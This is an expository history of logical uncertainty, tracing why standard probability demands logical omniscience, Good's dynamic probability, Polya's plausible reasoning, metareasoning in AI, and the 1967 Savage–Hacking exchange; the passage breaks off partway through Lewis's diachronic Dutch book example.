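# The history of logical uncertainty research, from dynamic probability to logical induction

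## What logical uncertainty is and why standard probability rules it out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement when logic or computation determines whether it is true, but the reasoner has not worked out the answer. Someone who knows how to compute pi but has never computed its 87,653rd digit is logically uncertain about that digit. Standard probability theory rules out this state because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. The British statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. Philosophers and logicians worked on it over the following decades, and in the 2010s it became a research topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI published a partial solution called logical induction in 2016.

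*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer to distinguish logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Suppose someone knows which program the computer runs but has not seen its output. If the input depends on an unseen coin toss, they can resolve their uncertainty about the output only by looking at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, their uncertainty is logical, because they have nothing left to observe and could work out the answer with enough time and paper. In practice people usually face a mixture of the two.

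Mathematicians hold graded beliefs of the second kind all the time, and some of these beliefs seem plainly better than others. The mathematician Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, if asked for the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Nothing about that digit is random, but no one has computed pi nearly that far. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the record computation ran for nearly 110 days and reached 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10^14.

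Yuan's other example is the chance that some large, complicated number N is prime. A theorem about how primes thin out suggests a first guess of 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of about a hundred digits, that is about 1 in 230. Noticing that N is odd doubles the chance to 1 in 115, and finding that 3 does not divide it raises the chance to about 1 in 77. These revisions are sensible, even though N was prime or composite from the start and they rest on no new observation of the world.

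### Why a coherent reasoner knows every theorem

To treat such beliefs as probabilities, one attaches numbers to sentences. *Provable* here means provable from some fixed set of axioms, and the usual choice is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that covers zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Its language is rich enough to express any claim about what a given program will output. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) has a compact definition of the standard requirement. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is *coherent* if

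1. P(A) = 1 for every provable sentence A,
2. P(A) = 0 for every disprovable sentence A, and
3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

The first condition states the trouble outright, and one might hope to escape by asking for less. But very little is needed to bring it back. Assume certainty about one trivial sum, 1+1=2, and assume that a combination of sentences that logic rules out gets probability 0. Then:

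1. If A implies B, "A and not B" cannot be true, so its probability is 0 and P(A) = P(A and B).
2. P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A), and no probability is negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B).
3. A provable sentence follows from any premise whatever. So if B is provable, 1+1=2 implies B, and P(B) ≥ P(1+1=2) = 1.

What does the damage is the word "implies". It covers every implication that holds, including those that nobody has noticed.

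Let A be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". A finite calculation determines the digit, and one can write that calculation out as a proof in Peano arithmetic. If the digit is a 7, then A is provable, so 1+1=2 implies A, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of A as of 1+1=2. If the digit is anything else, "not A" is provable and P(A) must be 0. The same argument applies to the other nine possible digits, so a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the rest. The natural answer of 1/10 for each digit is incoherent, even though the ten probabilities add up to 1. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) makes the general point that coherent probabilities cannot represent uncertainty about the output of a computation.

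Updating does not help either. By Bayes' theorem, someone who learns E should change their belief in H from P(H) to P(H and E)/P(E). If E is a theorem, P(E) is 1 and P(H and E) equals P(H), so the belief does not change. A coherent reasoner therefore learns nothing from calculation. Such a reasoner can still doubt sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan gives the example of someone who accepts Peano arithmetic and only later comes to believe that its axioms are consistent, which the axioms cannot prove if they are consistent. This is real uncertainty, but it differs from uncertainty about a digit of pi, which the axioms determine.

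Philosophers call this idealization *logical omniscience*: the reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. It was harmless in the problems to which Bayesians first applied their theory. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of judging from twenty tosses how strongly a coin favours heads, where anyone who understands the set-up can see all the logical relations at once. Pettigrew contrasts this with a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and must decide whether the formula ((p → q) → p) → p is always true. It is a tautology, known as Peirce's Law, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure at first and to grow more confident as each of the four rows of its truth table comes out true. Even the mildest form of the rule, which requires certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic, is therefore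 little improvement, since the student's formula is one of these and a formula with a hundred letters has a truth table of 2^100 rows.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for the axioms goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and it treats a degree of belief as a betting price. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow should regard 60 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If they also believe to degree 0.5 that it will stay dry, a bookmaker can sell them this ticket and another that pays $1 if it stays dry, for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather. If the two degrees were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1, and they would again lose 10 cents.

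A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the bettor but together guaranteeing a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against any prices that violate the probability axioms. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss against prices that obey the axioms. Together, the two theorems make coherence seem like a minimum requirement of rationality.

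The argument applies to theorems as well as to the weather. Anyone who prices a ticket on a provable sentence at 90 cents will sell it at that price and then have to pay out $1. With the digit of pi the loss is larger. Suppose a bettor prices each of the ten tickets at 10 cents. A bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor cannot exploit these prices, since the ten tickets together cost $1 and return $1. A second bookmaker, who has computed that the digit is a 7, buys the ticket on 7 for 10 cents and sells the bettor the other nine for 90 cents. The bettor pays out $1 against the 10 cents received, holds nine worthless tickets, and is down $1.80. The second bookmaker had no inside information about the world and had only done more arithmetic. Yet the bets form a Dutch book in the full sense, because the digit could not have been anything but a 7. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that the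 only complete protection is to know all the consequences of one's beliefs.

Such a loss does not necessarily show that the bettor is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that this depends on what "sure loss" means. If it means a loss that somebody could foresee in the current state of knowledge, a person can violate the axioms without being exposed to one. The test also gives odd results. A gambler who picks a digit blindly and declares complete certainty in it has one chance in ten of being coherent, while a person who gives each digit 10% has none, though few people would call the gambler more reasonable.

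Pettigrew traces the problem to which possibilities are considered when deciding whether a loss is guaranteed. If only logical possibilities count, the argument requires the bettor to be logically omniscient. If the possibilities also include whatever the bettor has not yet ruled out, such as the digit being a 3, the $1.80 is an ordinary lost bet. The philosopher Ian Hacking restricted the argument in this way in 1967. A rival defence of the axioms, which appeals to the accuracy of beliefs instead of bets, also depends on which possibilities are included.

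### Why more computing power would not be enough

A defender of the axioms can reply that they describe an ideal, and that people fall short of it only because they are slow. This is fair for a single digit of pi, because the digits of pi are *computable*, meaning that some program gives the right answer for every position after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many. A much stricter standard, which computer scientists usually use to define a fast program, is *polynomial time*. It requires the number of steps to grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method meets this standard, since it takes about n² steps. Looking for a factor of an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor up to its square root fails it, since that can take about 10^(n/2) steps. A program that works through pi one digit at a time would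 need at least 10^100 steps to reach the 10^100th digit, although the question fits on one line.

The reply fails for arithmetic as a whole, because no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, however long it runs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this by turning the supposed program into something that Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. The proof needs more than the fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. A coherent function may also give probability 1 to sentences that nobody can prove, so looking for probability 1 would not necessarily identify the theorems.

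Suppose the program can compute P(A) for any sentence A to any requested accuracy. Another program could then use it to go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either each sentence or its negation to a list. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. The new program computes both to more and more decimal places until one is clearly positive, and keeps that one. At each later step, it computes the probability that everything kept so far is true together with the next sentence, and the probability that everything kept so far is true together with that sentence's negation. At least one of these must also be positive, and the program keeps the first option it finds to be so. Continued forever, this generates a complete list, which never contradicts itself or the axioms because a contradictory combination would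 have probability 0. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can generate a complete list consistent with the axioms, so the program that computes P cannot exist.

Some coherent probabilities are at least *computably approximable*, meaning that a program can reach them in the limit by revising its estimates. One way to construct them is to go through a list of sentences and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and those already accepted. A program cannot do this directly, because it can never be sure that a contradiction will not turn up later, but it can accept sentences provisionally and withdraw one when it finds a contradiction. It changes its decision on any given sentence only finitely many times. Giving probability 1 to the sentences it ultimately accepts and 0 to the rest is coherent, if crude, and Mercier and colleagues obtain less trivial probabilities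 by averaging several such lists. However, one cannot tell at any finite stage how close the current estimate is to its final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such probabilities are of no practical use to finite reasoners.

### What a solution would have to supply

Convergence in the limit also puts almost no constraint on what a reasoner believes in the meantime. *Inductive Coherence* notes that an approximation to a coherent distribution might give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, and probability 1 from then on. It could give 99% probability to the digit being 3 until the calculation returned 7, and still converge to a coherent distribution. Some proposals, including Hacking's, don't require P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This permits uncertainty, but Garrabrant and colleagues object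 that it doesn't specify which probabilities the reasoner should assign before finding the proof.

Standard probability lacks rules for belief before a proof is found that a program with limited time could follow. Under such rules, a reasoner with no quick way to predict a distant digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If one sentence says that a program outputs 0 on the input 7, and another says that it outputs 1, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1 well before anyone has run the program. Evidence short of proof should also affect probabilities, but it is harder to say by how much. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by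 exactly 2, and they asked by how much they should. Coherence doesn't help answer this, because a coherent reasoner would have been certain of Zhang's theorem before Zhang proved it.

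## Good's dynamic probability, 1950 to 1977

I. J. Good (1916–2009) took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and won the Cambridgeshire chess championship in 1939. He spent the war breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, for part of that time as the main statistician in Alan Turing's team. Turing judged hypotheses there by starting with the odds on each one and multiplying them by a factor for every piece of evidence. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalls asking Turing one morning whether this was really Bayes' theorem, and Turing answering that he supposed it was.

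Good finished his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1948. Cambridge University Press declined it, and Good did nothing about the manuscript for months until Donald Michie, a friend from Bletchley who later became an AI researcher, told him to take a train to Manchester and fetch it. Another publisher published it in 1950.

The book contains the first fix for the problem of logical omniscience. Good allowed a probability to change through thought or calculation, without new empirical data. He introduced the idea on page 49, where he mentioned chess, and kept returning to it for almost thirty years. In 1968, in "Corroboration, Explanation, Evolving Probability, Simplicity, and a Sharpened Razor", he called it *evolving probability*. In 1977, in "Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge", he switched to *dynamic probability* because Michie, who co-edited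 the volume, preferred the word "dynamic".

### A change to one axiom

In the standard theory, the probability of E given H, written P(E|H), is 1 whenever H implies E, while in Good's version it is 1 when we have seen that H implies E. The *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003), which covers Good's publications, lists an "Axiom A4′ (for dynamic probability)" under the 1950 book, so there was a special axiom for this purpose before the name "dynamic probability" existed.

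The change is small, but it blocks the proof that a coherent reasoner must be as sure of every theorem as of 1+1=2. Under Good's axiom, the reasoner must be that sure of a theorem only after finding the implication.

People see more implications as time passes, so Good indexed their probabilities by time, writing P_t(E|H) for the probability of E given H at time t. One of his examples is the statement that the millionth digit of pi is a 7, to which he gave probability 0.1. If E is this statement and H is the definition of pi together with the rules of arithmetic, then P_0(E|H) = 0.1 before the calculation, and P_1(E|H) is either 0 or 1 after it. Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer computed a million decimals of pi in 1973 and found that the millionth is a 1. The right value for them was then 0, while 0.1 remained reasonable for anyone who had not seen their result.

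Good also applied the idea to the measurement of information. In information theory, learning that something of probability p is true conveys −log p of information. A theorem has standard probability 1, so learning it conveys −log 1 = 0, and by this measure a mathematician gets no information from a proof. Good's *dynamic information* uses the same formula, but p is a dynamic probability. With base-2 logarithms, which measure information in bits, learning a digit of pi that one had given probability 0.1 conveys about 3.3 bits. A proof of a conjecture that one already believed to degree 0.9 conveys only about 0.15 bits, whereas a refutation conveys about 3.3.

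The 1968 paper is about explanation in science, where a theory can gain credit because someone notices that it explains a known fact. Suppose a scientist starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a theory H. The scientist gives a fact E probability 1/4 if H is false and 1/2 if H is true, not having worked out what H implies about E. By Bayes' theorem, E multiplies the odds on H by (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, making them 1 to 2. Then, without making any new observation, the scientist proves that H implies E. P_t(E|H) rises from 1/2 to 1, so the factor rises from 2 to 4 and the odds on H become even. The calculation treats E as uncertain even though it is already known to be true, and philosophers argued over that step in the 1980s.

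### Judgments in, judgments out

Good thought the axioms needed a person's judgments to produce probabilities. He compared the theory to a *black box* that takes in judgments, applies the axioms to them, and puts out further judgments. The inputs don't have to be exact numbers. In a later survey, Good wrote that he had described partially ordered probabilities as more fundamental than sharp ones in about fifty publications since 1950. Partially ordered judgments, such as "A is more likely than B" and "P(A) is at least 0.6", may leave some pairs of statements unranked.

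The box also exposes inconsistencies. Suppose someone judges that P(A) is at least 0.6 and P(B) at least 0.7. These add up to 1.3, so the axioms imply that P(A and B) is at least 0.3. The person then notices that A and B cannot both be true, which makes P(A and B) equal to 0. They must revise at least one of the original judgments, and the axioms don't determine which. Until they noticed the conflict, they had broken none of Good's rules, even though A and B had been incompatible from the start.

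### Chess as an example

In chess, the rules alone determine whether perfect play from a given position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A logically omniscient player would know this result for every position without analysis. Good treated analysis as a way to improve one's estimate of the probability of winning. Against a human opponent, this probability also depends on the mistakes the opponent is likely to make, so it combines logical uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about the opponent's play.

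Chess players and programs often judge a position by adding up the values of each side's pieces, measured in pawns. The 1977 paper converts these totals into odds. If each extra pawn triples the odds of winning, an advantage of n pawns multiplies them by 3^n. A bishop worth 3.25 pawns then multiplies them by 3^3.25, or about 35.5. Starting from even odds and ignoring draws, a player who is a pawn ahead has a 75% chance of winning, and one who is a bishop ahead has a 97% chance. Turing's method at Bletchley used the same arithmetic to weigh evidence.

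A chess player might see that the pieces are equal and put her chances of winning at 50%. After five minutes' thought, she finds a forced series of moves that wins a bishop for nothing and raises her estimate to 97%, even though the position on the board hasn't changed.

### The cost of thinking

The usual principle of rational choice is to maximize *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good called this rationality of type 1. Rationality of type 2 maximizes expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. The difference matters to someone playing against the clock, for whom five minutes is a long time. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the distinction to a paper that Good published in 1952.

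Under Type 2 rationality, it is rational to leave the probability for the digit of pi at 0.1, even with a computer at hand, if the answer is worth less than the computing time. A defender of the standard axioms would have to call this a lapse, however sensible.

In 1977 Good used the same principle to value computer programs. Counting bits of dynamic information is not enough for this purpose, because a digit of pi that nobody needs may carry as many bits as a medical diagnosis. He therefore considered a program's expected utility net of the cost of running it. In symbols, if the program will face question i with probability p_i, its answer has utility u_i, and computing the answer costs c_i, the net expected utility is

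Σ p_i (u_i − c_i),

where the sum runs over all the questions. A program whose answers are worth 10 units each but cost 8 to compute has a net value of 2 per question. A cruder one, with answers worth 6 and a cost of 1, has a net value of 5 and is the better program.

This principle is difficult to use when deciding whether to keep thinking. The chess player should spend her five minutes only if she has a fair chance of finding something, and she has to estimate that chance before she looks. But the position already determines whether there is anything to find, so her estimate is itself a dynamic probability. Type 2 rationality is a rule for using such estimates, but it doesn't provide a way to make them.

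### Polya's qualitative alternative

The Hungarian-born mathematician George Polya also studied how people come to believe mathematical statements before they can prove them. The basic pattern in his *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It implies that 60 is such a sum, so finding that 60 = 7 + 53 makes the conjecture a little more credible.

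By Bayes' theorem, verifying a consequence B of a conjecture A raises the probability of A from P(A) to P(A)/P(B), as long as P(A) is positive and P(B) is less than 1. In the standard theory, however, P(B) is already 1 when B is a theorem, such as "60 is the sum of two primes", so checking B cannot support A. Dynamic probability allows P(B) to be less than 1 until B is checked. Someone who gives A probability 0.5 and B probability 0.8 can then check B and raise the probability of A to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

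Polya would have accepted that the probability rises but not the figure of 0.625. He thought that reasonable people could agree on the direction of such a change but that its size depended on the person, so he used the probability calculus only qualitatively. Good agreed that the sizes were personal, but he was willing to work with numbers, or at least with upper and lower limits. Polya's caution is reasonable for someone who only wants to understand how mathematicians think. It is less helpful for deciding whether another hour of computing is worthwhile, because "more credible" is not a quantity that one can weigh against computing time.

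### What Good left open

Good's axiom permits a probability of 0.1 for each possible value of the digit of pi, but does not require it. It also permits someone who knows nothing special about the digit to give 7 a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine values 0.01, which is plainly foolish. These probabilities add up to 1, so the black box reveals no inconsistency until somebody calculates the digit.

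The missing rule seems obvious in this case, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists it among the requirements for good reasoning. Without knowledge that bears on a claim, a reasoner should give it a probability that matches the rate at which similar claims are true, which for the digit of pi is about 0.1. But using the rule requires deciding which claims are similar. In 1977 Goldbach's conjecture resembled both other conjectures that had passed every numerical test and other conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove in two centuries. These comparisons could give quite different probabilities, and Good's theory provides no way to choose between them.

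Good also gave no general rule for updating probabilities from one time to the next. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, he had already discussed in 1950 that satisfying both coherence and Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience. A reasoner without omniscience needs something to replace Bayes' theorem, though the theorem still handles cases like Polya's, in which someone has a probability for B and then establishes that B is true. It is much less clear how far a mathematician should raise the probability of a conjecture after getting halfway through a promising proof, or after noticing that the problem looks like one solved earlier.

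Even the phrase "have seen that H implies E" is inexact, because a mathematician who reads a long proof once may have missed an error in it. If P_t(E|H) goes to 1 after that reading, no later evidence can lower it through Bayes' theorem. But if it goes to 1 only when an error is impossible, it may never get there.

### The value of a computation

AI researchers made more use of Good's work on when thinking is worth the time and effort than of his amended axiom. Horvitz and colleagues credit him with introducing the decision-theoretic approach to *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason, in a 1968 paper on searching for moves in games. Statisticians already had a theory of when an experiment is worth the time and effort, and Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, describes Good's crucial insight that the same theory applies to thinking. Good had proved in 1967 that free information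 never makes a decision worse on average. If thinking provides information in the same way, the reason to stop is the time and effort it takes.

The clearest example comes from medicine. In the 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (2013) considered programs that represent diseases and symptoms as a network of linked probabilities. Exact calculation in such a network can take far longer than a patient can wait, so a rough method may do more good than the correct one. Horvitz wrote that such limits lead even the strictest formalists to admire heuristics.

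Horvitz and colleagues considered a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The program has her symptoms but has not finished calculating what they imply. Horvitz and colleagues write φ for the probability of respiratory failure that the program would report if it had time to finish, and give the program a probability distribution over φ. If it has to act at once, it should use the average of that distribution. Since the program's network and the symptoms already determine φ, its uncertainty about φ is logical uncertainty.

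Their formula for the *expected value of computation* (EVC), in the simple case where benefits and costs can be added, is

EVC = [Σ p(v′|r′) u_o(v′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)].

Here v is the present result and r is the time and other resources spent so far. If the program continues until it has spent r′, it will reach one of several new results v′, each with probability p(v′|r′). u_o is the utility of acting on a result, and u_i is the utility lost by spending the resources. The first bracket is therefore the expected improvement in the decision, and the second is the utility lost in obtaining it.

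As an invented example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, using the ventilator has a utility of 80 if the patient is in respiratory failure and 60 if she is not, while withholding it has a utility of 20 if she is and 100 if she is not. If the probability of respiratory failure is 0.5, the ventilator has an expected utility of 70 and withholding it has 60, so a program that must act now should recommend the ventilator. Suppose that another minute of computing would move the probability to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. At 0.8 the best choice is the ventilator, with an expected utility of 76, and at 0.2 it is withholding the ventilator, with 84. The average is 80, which is 10 more than acting now. If a minute's delay lowers utility by 4, the EVC is 6 and the program should continue computing. If the delay lowers utility by 15, the program should act at once.

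If the extra minute would move the probability only to 0.45 or 0.55, the program would recommend the ventilator in both cases. The average utility would stay at 70, so the computation would have no value even though it made the probability more accurate. In *Rational Metareasoning*, Liu (1999) summarizes a chapter in which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald also make the point that computation is not worthwhile when it cannot make a difference or when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

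Russell and Wefald used this approach to decide which lines of play a program should examine in the board game Othello. Icard reports that their search algorithm was thirteen times more efficient than alpha-beta search, the standard method. Programs of this type usually estimate the probabilities that Good had left to personal judgment by sorting computations by easily recognized features and learning from experience how useful each type tends to be. This amounts to matching the rate among similar cases, which is feasible in Othello because the designer can choose the features and the program can play many games.

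The resulting estimates need not be coherent. A consistent reasoner's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates it expects to reach later, as 0.5 is the average of 0.2 and 0.8 in the ventilator example. Icard notes that the learned estimates routinely violate this condition and that the models sometimes fail to define proper probability distributions. They still improve performance when the features are well chosen.

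Type 2 rationality also came to seem too demanding a standard for real machines. The student notes on CogSci Summaries give the objection that it requires perfect management of deliberation, which is itself unrealistic. They describe an alternative, *bounded optimality*, in which a designer looks for the program that performs best among those a given machine can run. The designer can compare programs by their results, without a general rule for how strongly to believe an unproved statement.

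## Savage's question and Hacking's answer, 1967

In May 1967 the Western Division of the American Philosophical Association held a panel in Chicago on personal probability, the view that probability is one person's degree of belief. Ramsey and de Finetti had each arrived at this view, and the statistician Leonard J. Savage had made it the basis of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Sono (2001), in a Japanese commentary on Savage's doubts, points out that the book had a section on the view's shortcomings. Savage (1967) opened the panel with *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, about the problems that still puzzled him, and the philosophers Ian Hacking and Abner Shimony replied.

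One of the difficulties was that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would, but could not prove it. Good's principle of type 2 rationality already allowed for this cost, but Good left the probabilities to personal judgment, whereas Savage derived them from rules about choice.

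### Why the theory requires the computation

In Savage's theory, a *state of the world* is a possible list of answers to all the questions that bear on a decision. An *event* is a set of states, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps a person dry in the states where it rains and is a nuisance in the others.

The theory puts conditions on a person's preferences between acts. One condition is that if two acts have the same consequence in some states, replacing that consequence with another in both acts should not change which act the person prefers. Suppose two lottery tickets both pay $5 if tomorrow is dry and differ only in what they pay if it rains. Someone who prefers the first ticket should still prefer it if both instead pay nothing on a dry day.

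Savage derived probabilities from such preferences. A person who would rather have $10 if it rains than $10 if a coin lands heads treats rain as more probable than heads. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits any preferences that meet all his conditions. If two events cannot occur together, the probability that either occurs is the sum of their probabilities, and the set of all states has probability 1.

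Savage's theory gives the set of all possible states probability 1, which causes the trouble with pi. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible state, so the event "the digit is a 7" is the set of all states and has probability 1. Savage meant the theory to help a person "police his own potential decisions for incoherency". Someone who applies it to the ten possible digits will find that only one pattern of preferences is coherent, and that they must compute the digit to identify it.

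Adding the computation to the list of available acts does not help. Suppose naming the right digit wins $10 and computing it costs $3. For someone who gives each digit probability 0.1, a guess is worth $1 and computing is worth $7. For someone who follows the theory, naming the right digit is already worth $10, so paying $3 to compute it can only lose money. Such a person must therefore already know the result of a computation that, under the theory, is never worth doing. This makes Savage's suspicion understandable, though it is not yet a formal contradiction.

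### Costly, unknown and nonexistent algorithms

Hacking began *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 1988) by pointing out that the problem arises for whatever follows from a person's evidence, not only for truths of mathematics. He distinguished three cases. In the first, such as finding a digit of pi, there is a known algorithm, but using it would take more work than is sensible. In the second, no algorithm is known, either to anyone or to the person who has to decide. In the third, no algorithm exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every pair of sentences in the logic of "all" and "some", whether one follows from the other.

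Savage's phrase "the cost of thinking" best fits the example of the digit of pi, because an algorithm exists and one can estimate in advance how much work the answer will take. Without an algorithm, someone could think for a year and still have no answer.

The lack of an algorithm also makes it hard to settle bets, so Hacking considered bets that pay only when somebody finds out the answer. One of his examples was whether a string of sevens occurs in the decimals of pi. Finding the string would settle the question, but not having found it yet does not, since it may lie further on. If nobody ever finds the string or proves that it is absent, a ticket on its existence and a ticket on its absence both stay unpaid. Someone who bought both for 50 cents each loses a dollar, even though one of the two sentences is true. The price of such a ticket therefore has to reflect the chance that someone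 finds the answer as well as the chance that the sentence is true.

For short runs of sevens, computers had already answered the question by 1967. According to *A050286* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), the first run of three sevens in pi starts at the 1,589th decimal and is in fact a run of four. That is within the 3,089 digits that an IBM computer built for the US Navy had calculated in December 1954. Runs of five and six sevens start at decimals 162,248 and 399,579, within the 500,000 that Jean Guilloud and M. Dichampt had computed in Paris by early 1967. A run of seven does not start until decimal 3,346,228, so for that length the question was still open. A philosopher who had not seen the printouts could reasonably be unsure about the shorter runs too.

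### Axioms about what a person knows

Philosophers usually attach probabilities to *propositions*, which are what sentences express, and usually treat logically equivalent propositions as identical. On this view, if the digit is a 7, "the digit is a 7" and "1+1=2" express the same proposition, which no one can believe to two different degrees. Hacking attached probabilities to sentences instead, so a person can be sure of one sentence and unsure of the other.

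He then replaced logical possibility with *personal possibility*. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. "The digit is a 3" is personally possible for anyone who has not found out otherwise, although it may be logically impossible. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), gives a convenient version of the resulting axioms:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
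2. P(A) = 1 if the person knows that A is true.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the person knows that A and B are not both true.

The first is standard. The other two are weaker than their standard versions, which apply whether or not the person knows the logical facts.

Good had made a similar change to one axiom in 1950. Hacking also credited an earlier weakening to the philosopher John Vickers. Vickers's *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability* (1965) had argued that treating probability as a logic of partial belief gives a clear meaning to the consistency of such beliefs. His *Logic, Probability, and Coherence* (2001) said that anyone who equates probability with strength of belief faces a difficult question about how deductive logic constrains probability, because equating the two presumes logical omniscience.

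Under the weaker axioms, someone who knows that exactly one of the ten digits is right must give them probabilities that add up to 1. They may give each digit 0.1, but not 0.2.

How far this differs from the standard theory depends on what counts as knowing. The rule of inference called *modus ponens* lets a person conclude "q" from "p" and "if p then q". If people automatically knew everything this rule yields from what they already know, the theory would again assume omniscience. As Eells explains, logicians can derive all the truths of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", from a set of axioms with modus ponens as essentially the only rule, so anyone who knew those axioms would know every such truth. Hacking therefore adopted what he called the examiner's view of knowledge. A student can know p, know that p implies q, and know that modus ponens is valid, but if it has not occurred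 to them to put these together, they do not know q and an examiner would give them no marks for it.

Hacking set out a series of theories, ordered by how much of such knowledge they require. At one end is *realistic personalism*, in which only what the person actually knows counts. Stronger theories require people to know the consequences of what they know, and at the far end is a theory for a being with nothing left to work out, which he called "God's theory". Savage's pi example applies one of the more demanding theories to someone at the realistic end.

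All this rests on the idea that ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact deserve the same treatment. Eells finds it plausible that people should investigate some mathematical questions by experiment, as Hacking had urged, and gives blackjack as an example. The rules of the game determine which of several strategies has the highest expected winnings against the house, but the calculation was intractable, so researchers simulated many games on a computer and compared the results. De Finetti took a similar view in the preface to a 1974 book, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes. He wrote that uncertainty may concern the future, a forgotten past, or something that one could settle by computation or deduction but is unwilling or unable to make the effort.

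Shimony (1967) thanked Savage for his candour, contrasting him with scientists who bury philosophical questions under technical results, and said that Savage's questions were difficult. Hacking mentions that Shimony also alluded to an argument by the physicist Richard Cox, who had derived the rules of probability from general requirements on reasonable belief, without any betting. Cox's argument is useful for anyone who distrusts arguments based on betting, but it does not solve the problem with pi, since Cox required people to believe logically equivalent statements to the same degree.

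### Betting against someone who knows no more

The bookmaker had to compute the digit to take $1.80 from someone who priced each digit at 10 cents. Hacking required the opponent to know no more than the bettor about facts or logic. In his version of the theorem, such an opponent can construct a set of bets that guarantees a profit if and only if the bettor's prices violate the weakened axioms.

A price of 10 cents for each digit's ticket is then safe. At 20 cents per ticket, the opponent can sell the bettor all ten for $2, pay out $1 on the correct digit, and keep $1 without computing anything.

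The Dutch book argument covers only the prices that a person posts at one time. Hacking distinguished the *static assumption* of personalism, that these prices are coherent, from the *dynamic assumption*, that people use Bayes' theorem to update on what they learn. Violating the dynamic assumption doesn't expose a bettor to a Dutch book, because the bettor withdraws the old prices when announcing the new ones and an opponent can't bet against both sets at once. A person who thinks for an hour and changes their mind may not have learned any particular sentence to update on.

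David Lewis later showed that the dynamic assumption does have a betting argument behind it if the opponent knows the bettor's plans. Suppose a bettor gives a sentence e probability 0.5 and another sentence h probability 0.6 on the condition that e is true, but plans to raise h to 0.8 on learning e. The opponent makes two bets today:

1. The opponent buys from the bettor, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if h is true, with the sale cancelled if e is false.
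2. The opponent sells the bettor, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if e is true.

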